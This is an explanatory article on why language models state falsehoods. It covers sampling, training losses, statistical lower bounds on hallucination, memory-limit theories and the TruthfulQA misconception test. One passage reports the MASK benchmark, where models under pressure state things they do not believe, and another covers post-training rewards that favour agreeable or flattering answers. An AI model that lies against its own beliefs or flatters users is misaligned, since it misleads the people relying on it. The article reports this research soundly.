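# Known limitations of language models and how they inform efforts to make them more truthful

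## How language models answer questions, and what counts as a truthful answer

Language models are computer programs that learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to write replies to prompts. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. People use them to answer questions, summarise documents and write software. Their answers to common questions are mostly right, but their wrong answers tend to sound just as confident. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2025 test in which three chatbots were asked what the letters PGGB stand for. One replied "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied "I don't know".

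Researchers trace errors like these to several separate limitations in the text that models learn from, the training methods, and the tests that developers use to compare models. A remedy for one limitation may not help with another.

### From prompt to answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For the prompt "The capital of Australia is…", it might, in invented numbers, give "Canberra" 80%, "Sydney" 12% and "Melbourne" 3%, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens picked at each step.

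Models usually choose the token partly at random. Sampling straight from these probabilities would produce "Sydney" about 12% of the time. Developers can favor the more probable tokens by setting a parameter called temperature, T, below 1. Each probability is raised to the power 1/T, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. At T = 0.5, the share of "Sydney" falls to about 2%. Always taking the most probable token would give "Canberra" every time, but only because training happened to give the correct city the highest probability.

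Small models do make mistakes about this fact. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) shows the reasoning of a model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). When asked which city has the Sydney Opera House, the model wrote "Sydney, which is the capital" in its reasoning and answered Petersham. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters correctly named Canberra, then wrongly placed it on the northern coast and called it Australia's largest city. The leading models of 2026 rarely get a national capital wrong, so we can learn little about them from these outputs. The second output still illustrates the problem, because the model states the false claims in the same style as the true one.

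### Pretraining: learning what text is likely

The probabilities come mainly from pretraining, the first training stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. Training adjusts the parameters so as to reduce a penalty called the cross-entropy loss. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) write it as the average, over the training text, of

−Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where xᵢ is the token that actually came next. If an encyclopedia continues the Australian sentence with "Canberra", the model above pays −ln 0.80, or about 0.22. If a mistaken forum post continues it with "Sydney", the model pays −ln 0.12, about 2.12, and training responds by making "Sydney" more probable. No term in the formula records which of the two texts was right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) makes the same point about the data: pretraining text carries no true/false labels,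 so the model sees only positive examples of fluent language.

One plausible reason models get so much right is that correct statements agree with one another, while mistakes differ. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested how far this explanation goes by training models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The test measured the share of probability a model assigned to the correct solution, compared with every wrong solution the error generator could have written. A model that copied the frequencies in its training text would score exactly 50%.

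When the errors were random, a model of 86 million parameters showed a 59% preference for the correct solution, while smaller models showed none. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, no model of these sizes preferred the correct solution. The same contrast between random and consistent errors held in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. Models did prefer the truth to one false rule that was constructed differently, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. The percentages do not carry over to commercial systems because the models were small and the problems mostly artificial. However, the design does isolate the training objective, which disfavoured unpredictable errors but mostly not consistent ones.

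### Post-training: from text predictor to assistant

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not yet post-trained. It continues text, and the most likely continuation of a question may be another question. Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant by training it further on examples, human preferences or automatic rewards.

After pretraining, developers usually start by collecting prompts with good answers and training the model to predict those answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. This step uses the same loss as pretraining, but on better text.

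Next comes learning from human preferences. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard procedure, the model writes several answers to a prompt, people rank them, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the usual statistical assumption, under which the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their reward scores:

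P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If A leads by two points, it should win about 88% of comparisons. The developers then adjust the language model to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for changing too much from its original version. The score measures what raters like, so it rewards truth only as far as raters can recognise it and prefer it.

For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the rater with a program that checks the final answer or runs the code. Reinforcement learning with these automatic rewards plays a large part in producing reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) documents the development of the open Olmo 3 models, which started from one shared base model and were fine-tuned on worked reasoning, then trained on preference data and with rewards from automatic checks.

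Post-training can change which answers a model gives far more easily than it can supply missing facts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) states that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". For example, if a model never gives a person's correct birthday in any of its attempts, rewarding correct answers will not lead it to the right date.

### Three standards for an answer

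Suppose a user pastes in a travel leaflet that wrongly gives Sydney as Australia's capital, then asks what the capital is, and the model answers "Sydney". The answer is untruthful, because truthfulness means not stating falsehoods, whatever the model internally represents. It is faithful to the source, because faithfulness means saying only what a supplied document supports. Honesty means stating only what the model itself represents as true, with the confidence it has. The answer is therefore dishonest if the model represents Canberra as the capital but states "Sydney" as plain fact, and honest if poor training has led the model to represent Sydney as the capital.

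The opposite case, true but unfaithful, is common in summaries. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that added the year, 2016, to its summary of a news article about a London mayoral election. The year was correct, but the article did not contain it. The same summary invented a politician called Zac Goldwin, which was neither true nor faithful. Strict checks reject both additions. *Averaging Bias* (2026), for example, instructs an automatic judge to accept a sentence only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) uses finer labels that separate fabricated sentences from those that outside knowledge supports.

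The way summaries are checked can change how models compare with people. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in more than 70% of one-sentence summaries written by 2020 systems. By 2026, models often kept closer to the source than people did. But *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found that checking popular summaries of research papers against the source alone put human writers at a disadvantage, because they add accurate background that the papers lack.

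Truthfulness and honesty have a tidier relation, which Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, set out in logical form:

- Truthful: for every statement S, if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: for every S, if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: for every S, if the system believes S, then S is true.

An honest and undeluded system is therefore truthful. When a system states a falsehood, it either believes something false or says something it does not believe, and work on truthfulness can address either problem. A system that believes and states nothing is also honest, undeluded and truthful, so any useful test must also count how many questions the model answers correctly.

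Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness as the public standard because an outsider can check a statement against the world without settling what it means for a program to believe something. They also worried about a loophole they called strategic delusion, in which a system that is rewarded for a falsehood and also required to be honest satisfies both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue for honesty as a goal in its own right. They reason that no model can contain every fact about an unlimited world, but that matching a model's words to its internal confidence requires only information the model already contains. The two positions are compatible because the first concerns what outsiders should enforce and the second concerns what developers can achieve.

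Measuring honesty still requires a working definition of belief. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. They first give the model a task that rewards a false statement, such as writing a press release, then ask about the same fact three times without any pressure, and compare the statement with the belief. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the honesty scores are out of date. The lasting result is that accuracy and honesty moved in opposite directions, which means that a rising accuracy score is not evidence of rising honesty.

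### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers usually call a model's false statements hallucinations, but they disagree on what the word covers. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to work on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers kept that sense, but later authors extended the word to any fluent false statement. Liu and colleagues illustrate the confusion with a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but a researcher who tests general knowledge might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues propose that every test specify which reference counts as true and which source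 takes priority when sources conflict.

A second dispute is whether an error must be stated confidently to count as a hallucination. Suppose a model answers "possibly Sydney, but I'm not sure". *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) would count this if Sydney is wrong, because it defines hallucination to include any factually incorrect content. Yona and colleagues would exclude the hedged answer, since it warns the reader, who can then check. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) also takes the narrower view, but its audit shows that most research does not follow it. Of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

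How a model can avoid hallucinating depends on how hallucination is defined. If every error counts, the model has to either be right or abstain (decline to answer). If only confident errors count, it can also offer a guess and label it as one. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that under this narrower definition, a model that hedged every sentence would never hallucinate but would be useless. Hedges therefore have to match the model's actual uncertainty about each answer.

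From here on, hallucination means a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. A wrong guess that the model marks as a guess is an error but not a hallucination. Published hallucination rates often use other definitions, so a rate means little unless its definition is given.

### Where the limitations enter

Lamba and colleagues sort the causes of hallucination by whether they arise in data, training or use. Splitting training into its objective and post-training helps in choosing remedies. Adding testing as a stage also helps, because developers select models by their test scores.

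| Where the fault enters | What goes wrong | What kind of remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The text states some facts rarely and repeats some popular falsehoods. | Improve the text, or supply the missing facts when the question comes. |
| Training objective | Next-token prediction rewards likely text, true or not. | Find a signal that does separate true from false, inside the model or in later training. |
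| Post-training | Rewards can favour agreeable or overconfident answers. | Change what earns the reward, and give credit for admitting ignorance. |
| Testing | Scores that count only correct answers make a guess worth more than an abstention. | Make wrong answers cost more than abstentions. |
| Use | The model answers from memory, without a source, and sometimes at length. | Connect it to documents and check its claims one by one. |

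It is hard to tell why a model got a particular question wrong. As a simple first test, Kim and colleagues suggest rephrasing the question about ten times without adding hints. If any version produces the right answer, the model can reach the fact, and a change of prompt or sampling settings may be enough. If none does, the model probably needs outside information or more training. The result is only a first indication, because the model could pass with a lucky guess, or fail on ten phrasings when an eleventh might have worked. Few researchers take even this step. In the audit, 15% of the papers concluded that models need external knowledge, and most of those had never checked whether a different wording, instruction or sampling setting would be enough.

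Faults at different stages also compound. If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, the model still comes out of pretraining with a range of plausible dates, and it scores better on average by guessing one if the test gives no credit for "I don't know".

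## Why rarely stated facts come out wrong

A base model can only guess at a birthday that is missing from its training text. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) worked out how often such guesses have to be wrong. The rate depends mainly on the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, which a developer can measure.

The theory covers arbitrary facts, which no rule can settle. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about what a woman named Alexa Wilkins ate for lunch last Tuesday, and where. Someone who hadn't read that sentence couldn't work out its content from other text. By contrast, a model can learn the rule for comparing two numbers and apply it to pairs that weren't in its training data. Kalai and Vempala call such facts systematic and find no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong.

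### Estimating how many facts are missing

A developer cannot list the facts that a training set lacks, but can estimate how often they would come up using the Good–Turing method, which goes back to Alan Turing and was published by I. J. Good in 1953. Suppose a training set holds 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, including repeats, and 2,000 of them appear only once. If the developer removes one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that no copy of it remains among the other 9,999. The next statement from the same source would be compared with 10,000 statements instead of 9,999, so it also has about a 20% chance of being new. The share of statements that appear only once, called the singleton rate, therefore estimates how much of the source is missing from the training set. The error of this estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of statements.

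The next step uses calibration of whole statements. A model is calibrated if all the statements to which it gives the same probability, say one in a million each, also average one in a million each in the text it learned from. In the example, unseen birthdays make up about 20% of what the source produces, so a calibrated model must devote roughly 20% of its output to birthday statements it never saw. It has no information about which of these are true, and 364 of the 365 possible dates for each person are false, so nearly all of that 20% is false.

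Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound, which holds for at least 99% of training sets, is

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

The last two terms are tiny when false statements vastly outnumber true ones and the training set is large. The proof assumes that every training statement is true, that each document contains at most one fact, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. It also assumes that the model generates text without a prompt. Most of these conditions make accuracy easier than real training does, although Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that some messiness in real text might lower the hallucination rate.

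They also showed that a much higher general bound is impossible. They used a deliberately useless model that memorizes every training fact but, at a frequency equal to the singleton rate, outputs a random unseen statement instead of one of those facts. This model is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate never exceeds the singleton rate.

Collecting more text may not help much. In many large collections, the share of items that appear only once stays about the same as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicates from their training text, which raises that share.

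### From classifying statements to generating them

That first result didn't cover questions or allow "I don't know" as a reply. Kalai and colleagues added both in 2026 by comparing text generation with a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do this simpler task by computing the statement's probability and labeling the statement valid if the probability is above a cutoff.

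The version without questions needs the following symbols:

- V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of plausible but erroneous ones, and |V| and |E| are their sizes.
- p is the distribution of the training text, which contains no errors, and p̂ is the model's own distribution.
- err is the probability that a statement generated by the model lies in E.
- err_iiv is the model's error rate on the "is it valid?" test. Half of the test consists of statements drawn from p, the other half of statements picked evenly from E, and the cutoff is 1/|E|.
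- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that p̂ gives to the statements above the cutoff and the total that p gives to the same statements.

The theorem then states that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The proof has a separate case for each of the two possible mistakes on the test. In one, the model labels a false statement valid. That statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but it passes the cutoff only if the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|. It therefore adds more than twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

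Now suppose the true statements that the model labels invalid make up a share b of the training text, and so b/2 of the test. By the definition of δ, the model must give the statements below the cutoff a total probability of at least b − δ. The true ones can get at most 1/|E| each, or |V|/|E| in total, so the false ones must get at least b − δ − |V|/|E|. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

The bound is nearly exact for a single unknown birthday. There are 365 possible statements, one valid and 364 false, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model labels every date invalid. It is right about all the false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No statement lies above the cutoff, so δ is zero. The theorem therefore gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's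 actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. Suppose a model gives the statements above the cutoff a total probability of 60%, when they make up 70% of the training text. Scaling up the probabilities of those statements by a common factor would lower the cross-entropy loss, so training has not reached a minimum. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss with respect to this factor. A small δ is a weak condition, since even a model that gives every statement the same probability meets it.

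For questions about many people, the bound again involves the singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues use a neat argument to get there. Training cannot depend on a birthday that the data lacks, so the mathematician may pretend that someone draws the true date only after training has ended. Whichever dates the model has labelled valid by then, it will on average do no better than a coin toss on the validity test for that person. With at least 99% probability, this yields

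err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, Kalai and colleagues' rounded conclusion is that a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. With 100 million training examples, the correction terms come to about two percentage points, so the guaranteed minimum for a calibrated model is 18%. With one million examples, they come to about 12 points, and the theorem guarantees much less. The rate counts each question by how often it comes up, so a celebrity's birthday weighs more than a stranger's.

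National capitals appear many times in the training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero. The lower bound on errors is therefore also close to zero, and models rarely get capitals wrong.

In this theory, adding honest "I don't know" replies to the pretraining text does not fix the problem. A calibrated model learns how often people say "I don't know" to each question, which does not depend on what the model itself has missed. It would abstain that often and guess a date the rest of the time.

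### Testing the link by changing how often facts repeat

Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders cannot compute the singleton rate for a commercial chatbot's data. Miao and Kearns (2026), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, instead built small models whose data they controlled. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records and varied how often records repeated. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year.

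As the share of records that appeared only once (the singleton rate) rose from 0 to 100%, the share of invented records in the output rose almost linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The hallucination rate stayed well below the singleton rate because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts from the singleton rate, also rose. Miao and Kearns did not check the inequality term by term, so their result supports the direction of the relationship more than its exact size.

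Miao and Kearns then kept the singleton rate fixed and deliberately made the models miscalibrated. Counting 312 of the 5,000 training records (about 6%) twice cut hallucination by half in some runs. The extra weight made the models overconfident about those records, so they produced true records more often and unfamiliar combinations less often. When Miao and Kearns counted every record twice, the benefit disappeared because the relative frequencies returned to their original values.

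The same idea gave mixed results in neural networks, depending on the model and when examples were repeated. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned T5 and GPT-2, two families of small models from around 2020, on synthetic biographies. With a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination in the smallest T5 model by roughly 40%. In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, while repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8–10%. Repeating examples at both the start and the end had no effect in either family.

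Even where repetition worked, it didn't teach the model facts it lacked. When Miao and Kearns asked T5 to complete a particular person's birthday, its accuracy ended up about the same as before the repetition, while a model trained in the ordinary way kept slowly improving. The technique mostly changes which facts a model produces when the prompt leaves the subject open, so it does little for a user who asks about one obscure person. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model might start mentioning the repeated facts where nobody wants them.

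### When the model does not suit the task

Invented references to books and papers are among the best-known hallucinations, but the singleton rate does not explain them well. A publication usually appears in several places, such as the author's web page, a CV and other papers' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models invent references because they store titles less reliably than a database built from the same text would.

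The trigram model, an old kind of language model, is a simple example. It predicts each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of…" or the same sentence beginning with "He", it uses only the words "out of", so it must give "her mind" the same probability in both sentences, and likewise "his mind". If these are the only two possible endings and the two sentences are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. Avoiding this error requires a model that uses earlier words too, as every modern language model does.

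Counting letters causes a similar problem. A token usually stands for several letters, so the model has no direct access to the letters it must count. Counting follows a regular rule, so the singleton rate does not explain these errors.

### Why a limited memory accepts some falsehoods

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, offer an explanation that could also cover facts a model has seen many times. They remove unseen facts from the problem by assuming a closed world, in which the model studies a complete list of true statements and everything else counts as false. The model only has to remember which statements are on the list, but its memory is limited.

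This problem also occurs in Bloom filters, compact data structures that test whether an item belongs to a set. If a memory stored a 10-bit check code for each fact instead of the fact itself, a true statement would always match its code, but a false statement would also match by accident about once in 1,024 tries. The memory would hold no other information that could reveal the error.

Guo and Li prove that, when false statements vastly outnumber facts, the best possible memory behaves much like this one. They score the model's confidence with a logarithmic penalty, the kind of loss that pretraining also uses. The optimal model gives every fact the same high confidence. It gives most false statements zero confidence, but it gives a share q of them exactly the same confidence as the facts. The memory it needs is

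log₂(1/q) bits per fact.

With ten bits of memory per fact, q, the share of falsehoods that the model can't distinguish from facts, is about one in a thousand. With 20 bits, it is about one in a million. As the number of possible falsehoods grows without limit, bringing q to zero takes unlimited memory. A developer can't remove these falsehoods by demanding higher confidence, because any cutoff that excludes them also excludes the facts.

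A model that only has to accept or reject each statement can accept fewer false ones by rejecting more true ones. Guo and Li's theorem gives the best tradeoff between these two errors that any cutoff can achieve with a given amount of memory.

To test the theory, the researchers trained a tiny neural network with 15,145 parameters to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters. It gave some false strings the same high scores as the true ones, and the information separating true strings from false ones was only about 12% above the theoretical minimum for its error rates. The excess was 14–22% when they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, an open model with two billion parameters, on 10,000 made-up ID numbers or on real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. Pretraining helped the larger model learn faster but did not noticeably improve the trade-off between information and errors. These networks judged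 statements instead of writing answers, so the experiments support the theory of memory more directly than they explain any particular chatbot error.

According to Guo and Li, training uses most of the capacity of a model with billions of parameters for language and reasoning, which reduce the loss more than isolated facts do. Lists of such facts can take up little space in an ordinary file. For example, there are ten trillion possible 13-digit ID numbers, and an exact record of which 10,000 are real takes about 31 bits per number, or 40 kilobytes in total. A program that checked numbers against this record would never accept a false one.

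### Hallucination as a cost of saying anything new

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove a theorem about hallucination that, unlike Kalai and Vempala's, does not assume a calibrated model. They define a model's innovation as the total probability it gives to statements that do not appear in its training data. Suppose that at most one unseen statement in a million is true, and that the data gives no hint as to which. Their theorem then implies that, with at least 99% probability, at least 99.99% of the model's innovation goes to false statements. Under these assumptions, the only sure way to avoid hallucination is to repeat only what is in the training text.

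The conclusion depends heavily on the model having "no hint" about which unseen statements are facts. In this framework, a statement counts as a fact if the source of the training text could have produced it, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. That assumption may be reasonable for details such as what a stranger ate for lunch, but it is wrong for sums, translations or conclusions that follow from known premises, where a model can say something new and be right. Das and Srivastava point out that feedback on a model's outputs might reduce hallucination without suppressing novelty.

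*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with one that fits scientific research better. The paper adds a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data makes plausible but does not settle. If a share γ of the model's guesses on the frontier are true, the model makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries there for every hallucination. This ratio is one when half the guesses are true and three when three quarters are.

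In their main experiment, Uzunoglu and colleagues had two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, propose the chemical formula of a material with given properties. The training formulas came from a database as it stood in November 2024, and the test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 version. The researchers varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. The higher this share was, the more often the models proposed the exact new material. The pattern persisted when the researchers held the number of different combinations fixed, so variety alone does not explain it.

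In a separate test of gpt-oss-20b, on unseen formulas from the older version of the database, discoveries and hallucinations rose together. Training for three or five passes over the data, instead of one, flattened the relationship between one-off examples and discoveries. Removing or repeating rare facts to reduce hallucination may also reduce discoveries, because the same facts seem to help a model make good guesses beyond its data. The evidence is narrow, since a proposal counted as a discovery only if it matched a recorded material exactly, and the tests covered only materials science and DNA sequences.

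### Is hallucination inevitable?

Some papers make a much broader claim, that no language model can ever stop hallucinating. The best known, *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu et al., 2024), adapts a technique that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It numbers all possible models and all possible prompts, then defines the correct answer to prompt 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to prompt 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one prompt wrong. The paper extends the argument to infinitely many prompts and to every model that a computer could run.

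The mathematics is sound, but it shows only that, for some set of correct answers, every model will get some wrong. The proof constructs those answers specifically to contradict the models, and it gives no reason to think that facts about birthdays, case law or chemistry are like that. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses the same construction and concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". That does not follow, because the infinitely many prompts a model gets wrong could still make up less than a billionth of what people type.

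*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger theorem than Xu and colleagues did: there is a single set of acceptable answers on which every model fails infinitely often. According to its title, such failures can still be made rare enough not to matter.

These proofs also depend on what counts as failure. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives the example of asking a model for a grammatical sentence it cannot generate, and treats a refusal as a failure to complete the task. But a model that replies "I can't do that" has not stated anything false. If "I don't know" were an acceptable answer to every prompt, a program that always gave that answer would never hallucinate, and the construction would no longer work.

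Other assumptions lead to the opposite conclusion. In a 2024 theorem by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, an algorithm is given one correct string after another from an unknown language in a known collection, and must produce new correct strings of its own. If the languages in the collection can be put in a numbered list, some algorithm eventually stops making errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) extends this work to collections too large for any such list. For every error rate above zero, up to and including 100%, it constructs a collection on which an algorithm can achieve that rate but no lower one. The algorithm in this theory chooses which strings to produce and never has to answer a question, so the positive theorem doesn't guarantee anything about chatbots either.

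The statistical bound for base models is closer to practice, and its formula shows how a model can avoid errors. Suppose the singleton rate is 20%, and post-training has produced a model that answers every question it saw answered in training and says "I don't know" to all others. It makes no errors. All its probability lies on replies above the cutoff, but those replies make up only about 80% of the training text, so δ is 20%. Subtracting δ from the singleton rate leaves a guaranteed minimum of zero errors. Kalai and Vempala accordingly warn against taking their result to mean that hallucination is inevitable. The model in this example is miscalibrated only in the sense that its probabilities don't match its training text, and it can still report accurately how confident it is in an answer.

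| Theorem | What it assumes | What abstaining changes | What looking things up changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton-rate bound (Kalai and Vempala; Kalai and colleagues) | The model imitates its training text and answers from memory about facts that follow no rule. | The model stops imitating the text, so δ grows and the bound can fall to zero. | The missing fact arrives with the question. |
| Limited memory (Guo and Li) | The model has a fixed memory, and false statements vastly outnumber facts. | False acceptances fall, but the model also rejects more true statements. | The facts no longer have to fit in the model's memory. |
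| Innovation (Das and Srivastava) | All unseen statements are equally likely to be true. | The model makes fewer new claims. | A source shows which unseen statements are true. |
| Diagonal argument (Xu and colleagues) | The correct answers contradict every model somewhere, and refusing counts as an error. | The proof fails if refusing is always acceptable. | A fixed database changes nothing, because model and database together are just another program on the list. Outside information can help. |

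### What the diagnosis recommends

The right remedy depends on why a fact comes out wrong. If a birthday is missing from the training data, the model needs to look it up or decline to answer. Training can teach it to decline, provided that developers' tests do not reward guessing. If the model gets a book title wrong even though the title appears many times in the data, it needs a more reliable store of facts. Kalai and Vempala suggest having the model consult a database of facts as it writes, and they expect this to help even if the database contains only facts from the training text.

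Guo and Li's analysis supports the same remedy and adds two that change the model itself. Developers can fine-tune a model on facts that matter for its job, so that it devotes more memory to them. They can also put more weight on rejecting false statements during training. In Guo and Li's experiments, networks that were pushed harder to recognise every true string accepted many more false ones. For tasks like counting letters, where the facts follow a rule, changing how the model receives the text or letting it run a short program makes more sense than showing it more examples.

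None of these theories explains every false answer. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors, which makes it more striking that models would still hallucinate. But because of this assumption, the singleton rate doesn't predict whether a model will repeat a popular myth. A myth that appears in thousands of documents has a singleton rate of zero, and a model can learn it as thoroughly as the name of a capital.

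## False beliefs and flattery learned from people

A larger training set may contain facts that a smaller one lacked, such as a person's birthday, but it will also contain more copies of popular myths. Collecting more human ratings has a similar drawback if raters prefer answers that agree with them. In both cases the training signal favours the falsehood, so a model that learns better can become less truthful, and any remedy has to change what training rewards.

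### A test built from common misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) separates errors that better learning would fix from errors that it would make worse. GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, gave 1241 × 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643. A model that had learned its training text better would make fewer such mistakes. But the largest GPT-3 also answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, which people often write. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, a false answer that is likely in the training text.

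TruthfulQA contains 817 short questions meant to provoke false answers that models learn from people, in 38 categories that include health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers first wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest GPT-3, and threw out those it consistently got right, which left 437. They used what they had learned to write 380 more, which they did not try on the model first.

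The graders judged claims by whether they were literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false. Because "I have no comment" counts as truthful, they also recorded whether each answer was informative.

A person with internet access answered 250 of the questions and was truthful on 94% of them. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, scored 58%. With an ordinary prompt, the same model scored 20%. Most of the gain came from noncommittal replies. With the prompt for truthful answers, the share of informative answers fell from 98% to 63%, and the share that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%, compared with 87% for the person.

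### Why larger models did worse

With the ordinary prompt, the smallest GPT-3 model (350 million parameters) was truthful on 37% of questions, while the largest (175 billion) was truthful on 20%. In GPT-Neo/J, a similar open family, the largest model scored 17 points lower than the smallest.

Imitation would explain this trend, but so would questions whose wording happened to confuse large models. To test these explanations, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form. Larger models did better on the altered questions. Rephrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores. GPT-Neo/J also showed the downward trend, even though nobody had selected the questions to make it fail.

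The full results somewhat weaken the finding that larger models are less truthful. The smallest GPT-3 scored higher on truthfulness partly because it often gave uninformative answers. Its share of answers that were both true and informative was 14%, compared with 18% for the largest model. On the 380 questions that Lin and colleagues had not tested beforehand, the average truth score fell from 0.38 at 350 million parameters to 0.26 at 6.7 billion, then rose to 0.28 at 175 billion. The last step of the overall decline therefore came from the questions selected to be hard for the largest model.

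### What changed after 2021

Lin and colleagues expected that training models to do something other than imitate text would improve truthfulness more than making them larger. The first results supported this. *WebGPT* (2021) describes GPT-3 models that OpenAI fine-tuned with human feedback to search the web before answering. All of them were more truthful than any ordinary GPT-3 model, and the larger ones gave more answers that were both true and informative.

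Curating the pretraining text is a more direct way to keep models from repeating the myths in it. DeepMind did this for its 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, by filtering more heavily for high-quality and scientific sources. According to Lin and colleagues, Gopher's scores rose very slowly with model size. Gopher also differed from GPT-3 in other ways, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the filtering.

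Post-training had a larger effect in GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, while the version trained on human feedback was much better. OpenAI did not check whether the post-training data contained TruthfulQA questions, so some of the gain may be memorisation.

Post-training can also make models less truthful. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) measured open models before and after training on human preferences and found that multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average. Supervised fine-tuning, which came before the preference training, caused most of the drop. The content of the post-training data evidently matters more than whether a model has had post-training.

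By 2025 the trend with size had reversed. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, by the test's creators, notes that the most capable models now tend to score highest, and that scores seem to rise with size even among base models. Base models still do substantially worse than post-trained models of equal general ability. This is better evidence that post-training helps than GPT-4's gain alone.

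*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) studied 14 model families and found that models that reasoned better were less truthful below a critical size but more truthful above it. The critical size ranged from 0.12 billion parameters in the OPT family to 7 billion in Falcon, though the Falcon estimate is based on three models. Misconceptions still lead very small models to wrong answers. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters scored 22.4% on TruthfulQA, where guessing would give about 26%.

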